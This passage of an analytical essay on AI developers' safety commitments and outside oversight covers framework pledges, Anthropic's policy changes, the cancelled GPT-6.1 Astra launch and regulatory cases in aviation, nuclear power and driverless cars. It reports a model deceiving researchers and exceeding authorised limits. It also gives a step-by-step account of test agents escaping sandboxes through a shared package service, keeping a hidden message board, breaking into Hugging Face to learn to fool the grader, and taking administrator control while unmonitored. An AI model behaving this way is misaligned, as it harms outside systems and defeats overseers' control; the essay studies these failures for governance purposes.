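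Several plausible measures did not reliably help. One was having agents review each other's work, in some versions with explicit instructions to look for safety problems. Another was telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Companies often tell human staff the same thing, and almost all the nuclear workers in Morrow's survey agreed with it, but their agreement predicted little. When everyone shares a duty equally, each may assume that someone else is handling it.

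This mostly supports the case for standards. A few written sentences were enough to create the safety lead, and a standard could require every team of agents to have one. A company with a human safety lead also has to worry about whether that person will be brave enough to delay a release. The specification had less effect by itself, which fits the concern in the second view that a document does not make anyone check.

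The experiment leaves out much of what culture means in a human organisation. The agents had no careers to protect, no memory of what happened to the last agent that objected, and no manager pressing for an earlier release. They were also already willing to protect patients, since most of the models did so when working alone. A safety lead running on a model without that willingness might do nothing useful with its authority. The results come from one company's models on tasks designed to force a conflict, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had checked their work.

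Giving an agent more authority also creates risks. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that take initiative beyond it can cause harm. A safety lead allowed to change any file could also break other agents' correct work. In the sepsis task, neither the lead nor the specification removed the conflict between the two goals. Whoever deployed such a team would still have to raise the budget or decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

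## Whether AI developers keep their written commitments

AI developers have put many of their safety decisions in writing. These promises are a good test of whether companies follow written rules under commercial pressure, because the companies chose the wording themselves and the money at stake has since grown enormously. Some promises, such as publishing a document, are easy to keep, while others, such as halting a model or giving up computing power, could make a company lose its place in the market. If commercial pressure leads companies to break their promises, we would expect them to break the second kind more often.

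### Publishing and testing

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided each commitment into criteria and scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

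A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Some protection may still have existed, because companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The commitments were also loosely worded. They applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, so a company that never built such a model had arguably promised very little.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find published frameworks from only 12 of the 20. This is a poor record, because writing a framework is much easier than delaying a model. The signatories had also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This was the most demanding part of the promise, and only eight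 of the 20 had published a framework that set conditions for halting development.

The quality of the frameworks also varies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could fix much of the shortfall without new science. But the Seoul text did not require most of these criteria, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments.

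The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers practice more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The grades reflect the panel's judgement of how safe a company's practices are, so a company that had promised very little could keep every promise and still get a D.

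When developers publish their safety tests matters, as well as whether they do. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, but the public could already use the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, lists four lapses by the company in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out standard ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. One group of tests could not show that the model was as far below the danger level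 as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak tests could have mattered, because a model that performs below its real ability in testing may cross a threshold unnoticed. The company's remedies are more revealing. It began tracking the weaknesses in its testing, but it dealt with the other three lapses at least partly by rewriting the policy, which included extending the three-month interval to six months. But few other developers have published such a list. As with the nursing units that reported more mistakes, a company that admits to four lapses is not necessarily worse than one that admits to none.

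### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the protections in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. The company kept its existing safeguards against theft and against help with chemical and biological weapons, but it moved the strictest requirements for future models, such as protecting weights from hackers working for a government, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

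Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that one developer might find the highest safeguards impossible to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

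Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The two developers in the earlier example reason the same way, since each loses by being careful alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Deciding whether a model had crossed one also left a lot of room for judgement. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that the threshold was becoming hard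 to rule out and that doing so depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of AI progress into one. The company also stopped promising a full argument that it had dealt with the risks at the lower level. It did, however, publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

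Anthropic had once before relaxed a requirement shortly before it took effect. On 14 May 2025, it amended its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It first applied the standard eight days later. The company called the revision minor, and no standard can prevent every theft. But a developer that makes such changes can comply fully with a rule it has just made easier to meet.

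The old promise to pause was never absolute. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund write that many people nevertheless took the promise to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They think the company was right to state its limits honestly rather than leave in place a promise it would not have followed, partly because they had never expected it to pause. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

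Anthropic changed the policy openly and had always said it would revise it, so this was not strictly a breach. But an if-then commitment is meant to bind a company later, when keeping it has become difficult. Anthropic's policy worked while compliance was moderately demanding. The company says that having to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, and that it put the required safeguards in place with reasonable effort in 2025. It withdrew the commitment before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become extremely difficult or impossible.

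The new policy has some checks that the old one lacked. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including those used only inside the company if it thinks they add significant risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals, and by April 2026 it said it had met two. That month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. However, the goals are not binding, and Williams and Freund compare much of the arrangement to a company "grading its own homework".

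### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

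The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. The criticism therefore comes from more than one camp, but people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI may have signed for very different reasons. Some also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor.

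The statement's most relevant charge is that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company did weaken them, but it announced the February change with a long explanation. "Quietly" fits the 2025 change to a footnote better. The charge of racing is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies might take the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of its influence. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, without adding anything in return.

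### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed in late September 2026 that it had abandoned the commercial launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its actions accurately, as Geo News (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, where these faults would do the most damage.

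It is less clear which written rule the model failed. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. But METR's December 2025 comparison lists only three risks in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It does not list deception or overstepping instructions. OpenAI had announced stricter requirements on these points only in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The model may therefore have failed a rule that was a few weeks old.

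OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers do not want an agent that uses their apps without permission and then misreports what it did. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it had another new model to sell. Another accident so soon after the break-in could have been ruinous. These reasons do not mean that the safety concerns were insincere, but they made the decision easier than it would have been for a profitable model with a less visible fault.

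OpenAI made a more expensive decision over the summer. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to safety work and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company says these steps caused significant costs and delays. Together with the cancelled launch, they are the best evidence that a leading developer will give up time and money for safety. Both decisions followed a serious accident, so they are weaker evidence of what the company would do without one.

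### Computing power for the Superalignment team

OpenAI reportedly broke the best-known promise of resources for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

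Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew, because the promise was for a fifth of what the company had in 2023. If the total doubled every year, the team's share would fall to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also published no schedule and did not say which work would count, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was on track.

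Developers have since given fewer numbers, which makes this kind of commitment harder to verify. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring its models, but did not say how much. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its published safety goals, which they think would cost it relatively little.

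### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented failure of a developer's own safeguards, because OpenAI and outside investigators both published long accounts of it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

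Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents could reach a shared internal service called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages and could connect to the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents used Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

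| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board in use and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
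| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory | Security staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume |
| 8–10 July | Agents got out again, set up a new message board and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Did not detect the attack |
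| 16–17 July | No further attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led staff to the agents; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI had two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

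OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, but METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the code. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

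Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents had been trained to keep trying, and the test did not reward them for reporting that a task was impossible.

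### Which safeguards OpenAI had and did not use

OpenAI already had several safeguards that might have prevented the attack or limited it:

- Isolation was in place, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to get out.
- The filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers were off. OpenAI did this deliberately, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.
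- The standard instructions and automatic reviews that customers' agents work under were absent too. In OpenAI's later experiments, its usual customer set-up made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same kind of test.
- OpenAI used other AI models to monitor the written reasoning of its agents in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests.

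Switching off the filters was defensible, because a test of full ability needs them off. Running the test without monitors is harder to defend, because monitors would not have affected the agents' scores. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system after the attack, using what it had learned, so the early July version might have done less well.

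Staff at the company also had at least three chances to act. The team that saw the message board in late May did not manage to alert the leaders who handled the July outage, and those leaders did not realise its significance. The staff on call on 27 June traced the activity to the message board but let the test continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. The security staff who rebuilt Artifactory fixed the flaws they knew about and allowed the tests to restart two days later. As in the earlier example of an agent that finds a stray password, nobody had written down what such a finding means, and staff had to pass the news up to their superiors.

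OpenAI had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but it is only now adding a procedure for models that misbehave. The new procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Responders to the most severe alerts must already pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule like that would probably have stopped the test in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

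Turner, Scorah and Koch correctly complain that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had done so. OpenAI says it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and that it told the public a day after it found out. If so, the main failure in this case was in detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents. The complaint about late disclosure is stronger for other incidents. Turner, Scorah and Koch list later reports of attacks by OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites.

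The outside investigation did not settle these questions. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and both sides agreed to exclude the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that every important removal is noted in the report. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read it. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

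Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

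The researchers give different accounts of their cases. Korbak, a point of contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep the reasoning of AI models readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

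Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can still tell them more than the company has approved, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To find out, an outsider would need to read OpenAI's investigation and compare these cases with how it treated other employees who mishandled information. Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with speaking up, so the three cases may not share one explanation.

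The effect on other employees depends less on who is right about the dismissals. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. METR's investigators had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and praised their openness. The next researchers METR asks to interview will know that a colleague lost his job over contact with it, and they may well say less.

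Anthropic has a written policy against retaliation too. In early 2026 it added more ways to report a breach of its safety framework and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. No public case shows whether the policy works. OpenAI's written rules on raising concerns also looked reasonable before anyone had reason to test them.

### What kind of failure each case was

The cases call for different remedies, depending on whether a company lacked a rule, failed to apply one, changed it or followed it.

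| Case | Type | Main reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks promised in Seoul | Unapplied by eight companies | The promise was clear and had a deadline |
| Protection of model weights promised to the White House | Unknown | Companies publish too little to judge |
| Anthropic's weak or late tests in 2023–24 | Unapplied, then partly changed | The company reported the lapses and loosened some of the rules |
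| Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons | Worked | The company built what the policy required |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Changed | The company withdrew it before it became most expensive |
| Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worked | OpenAI held back a model after it did badly in safety tests |
| Computing power for the Superalignment team | Unapplied, according to press reports | The team reportedly never got its share |
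| Monitoring of the ExploitGym agents | Unapplied | OpenAI had the monitors but did not run them on these tests |
| Response to the warnings in May and June | Missing | Staff had no clear rule on when to escalate or stop |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Disputed | The evidence is private |

Some of these labels are debatable. OpenAI mainly failed to extend an existing practice, since it had the monitoring tool, knew why it was useful and used it elsewhere. But it had apparently never promised to monitor every evaluation, so one could call that rule missing rather than unapplied.

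On the whole, developers kept their expensive promises less well than their inexpensive ones. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI reportedly failed to deliver the computing power it had promised. The cancelled launch is an exception, however, and eight companies failed to publish a framework even though doing so would have cost them little. Neglect therefore explains some failures better than commercial pressure does. There is also no sign that anyone left the monitors out of the tests to save money.

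Each of the three views helps with a different problem here. Clearer written rules would have helped the staff who did not know when to stop a test. Applying an existing safeguard everywhere takes people with the time and authority to look for gaps, as supporters of the second view argue. But neither would have kept Anthropic's pause commitment in place, because the company changed it after careful consideration. Only someone outside the company could have prevented that change or made the same rule apply to its competitors.

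Outsiders have very little of the information they need to judge AI developers. They do not know how developers divide their computing power, how many models failed a test before the company adjusted them and tried again, or what research-only models are doing. A research-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's decision to cancel one launch after bad safety results is good news, but it is hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows whether other models had similar results.

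## What outside oversight has added

Supporters of outside enforcement would expect an organisation to become safer when outsiders check it, even if its written rules stay the same. There have been few chances to test this in AI, so the best evidence again comes from older industries, starting with ordinary workplaces.

### Workplace inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). All 818 had to obey the same safety regulations, so the comparison comes close to measuring what an inspection adds to a written rule.

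Inspected firms then had 9.4% fewer injuries than the trend at the other firms would predict, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Some evidence suggests the improvement lasted at least five years. The average firm had 34 employees and injury insurance claims of about $25,000 a year, so the saving was roughly $6,600 a year. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

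The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of firms' own logs because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, and fuller logs would make a firm look more dangerous.

The US Department of Labor's review of this study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence only "moderate", although Levine calls the study a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list the agency drew names from, so they had to find comparison firms by matching. Some of those firms might have been on the list and escaped inspection for a reason other than chance.

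A later study by the same three researchers followed 13,251 sites on a list of workplaces with very high injury rates. The federal safety agency, OSHA, had randomly selected some of them for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder of the study, serious injuries fell 3% at the selected sites over about four years. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the selected sites, so the effect of a visit was about 3% divided by 0.8, or 4%. If inspections did nothing, a result that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

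The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger reduction in serious injuries, 9% over five years. The two estimates cover different periods. The lower one also does not adjust for the 24% of unselected sites that OSHA later inspected, and those later inspections would hide part of the benefit.

Even on the lower estimate, inspections look like good value. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which works out to $4,250 per injury, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which sites to inspect.

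These effects are smaller than the 20% reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for certified American sites. But the certified sites had volunteered, while the sites in the lottery had no choice. The inspection studies also do not measure any benefit at firms that improved safety because an inspector might come.

These findings do not prove that punishment caused the improvement. Levine notes that firms may have improved because they had to correct a violation, because the inspector told them something useful, or because the visit made them think about safety. Someone inspecting an AI developer would also have a much less settled idea of what to look for than a factory inspector, who knows what a missing machine guard looks like.

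### The Boeing 737 MAX

Oversight failed badly where the regulator depended on the company for most of its knowledge. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new subsystem that Boeing had played down to regulators repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did some of the checking on the FAA's behalf, under a programme required by Congress that delegated some certification work to manufacturers. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Boeing had also made the subsystem much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff assessing it did not know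 about the change.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Good Morning America quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died". Democratic staff wrote the report, but its main criticisms of the certification process were not partisan, and Congress tightened the rules for delegation later that year.

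The case counts against the first view because the aircraft met the standard. It also counts against a simple version of the third, because the regulator, the FAA, had the legal power throughout to keep the aircraft on the ground but lacked the information and independence to use it in time.

Delegation is hard to avoid, however, because a regulator could never employ enough engineers to repeat a manufacturer's work. American passenger airlines also went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash under the same system of delegated certification. AI regulators would face the same shortage of experts and would have far less experience of the technology. If they rely on developers' own tests, they will at least need staff who can tell when a developer has changed something important.

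### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators tried another way to get expert inspectors, by inspecting each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One of its founders later told the federal regulator that many in the industry agreed they "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

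Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO, which sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says INPO's standards go well beyond the regulator's. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) explains that INPO has no legal authority over its members and that they did not create it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can fine them.

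INPO's influence comes from money and embarrassment. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, a plant's INPO rating affects its insurance premium and cover, and INPO can take a complaint to the company's board. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that these pressures are why INPO works. Federal law makes American operators share the cost of a serious nuclear accident, so each has a reason to worry about the others. A plant outside INPO would also find it almost impossible to get insurance. He says the NRC contributes little except paperwork.

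The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is evidence against that last claim. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives left the following year. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO's peer pressure depends on a regulator in the background. James Ellis, who once ran INPO, says in slides for a talk that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient" (Ellis).

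Both bodies can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

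Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. Peer review would be harder in AI than in either industry. Nuclear utilities mostly serve different regions and lose little by sharing their methods, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard theirs. AI developers also have no shared insurance scheme to make one company's accident expensive for the rest. Even in the nuclear industry, several new companies are now reluctant to join INPO, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

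### Uber's crash in Tempe

Driverless cars are the closest test for AI, because they are autonomous systems with public accident investigations. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in March 2018. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone.

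The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking.

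The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause; she had been looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of precautions against complacency among them, and attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". It cited "insufficient oversight" of testing by Arizona as another factor, since the state had invited companies to test there and required very little of them.

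The NTSB told the Senate that Uber's self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management. The division had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Arizona could have asked about both problems before letting the cars onto its roads, without any theory of culture. This evidence is therefore less open to the circularity objection, which warns that investigators can easily blame culture after an accident.

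Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and never resumed in Arizona, where the governor had suspended its permission. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had put two operators in each car and begun monitoring them in real time. It had also removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The company hired people with safety experience and began to build a safety management system, the kind of organised risk management that airlines use. It sold its self-driving division in 2020, so the long-term effect of these changes is unknown.

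The public death, the governor's decision and the federal investigation all pushed Uber in the same direction, so their effects are impossible to separate. The legal penalties fell mainly on the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

### Cruise's missing account

In 2023 California had much more control over testing than Arizona had in 2018, and its officials used that control. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

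Pulling over after a collision is normally the safe thing to do, but Cruise's software applied that rule in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Any developer might have a failure like this. Cruise's later statements to officials did far more damage to the company.

Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event in meetings with regulators. Connection problems kept some regulators from seeing the dragging, and Cruise "did not verbally point out these facts", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The company also kept giving the media incomplete accounts. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

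Cruise had hired Quinn Emanuel to find out what went wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Self Drive News. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise misunderstood its obligations to the public (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to deceive regulators (CBT News).

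Government investigators then went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its account of the crash had left out the dragging. A company's law firm and a prosecutor may read the same documents differently, and they apply different legal tests. Still, California would have been wrong to wait for the company's own investigation and accept its conclusion as final.

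Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Fortune (2024) reported that one California proceeding could lead to a penalty of $1.5 million, and that Cruise had offered $75,000. Cruise eventually paid $112,500 in that case, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors, or about $2.1 million in total.

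Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. The company stopped its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The power to halt a product is therefore a stronger deterrent than most fines, at least for a company with no other product.

Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same rules and kept its permits. In a 2025 paper, its own researchers reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The rules alone cannot explain why the two companies fared differently. California's intervention removed a company that had not been open with the state, but it was not what made Waymo's cars safe.

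### Rules for driverless cars in 2026

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that testing on public roads needed safety risk management requirements. American federal law still does not require a driverless-car company to have an audited safety management system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the ordinary vehicle safety standards, and NHTSA can order recalls. Companies must also report certain crashes, a duty Cruise broke. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme that would include independent assessment of safety cases and safety management, but joining would be voluntary.

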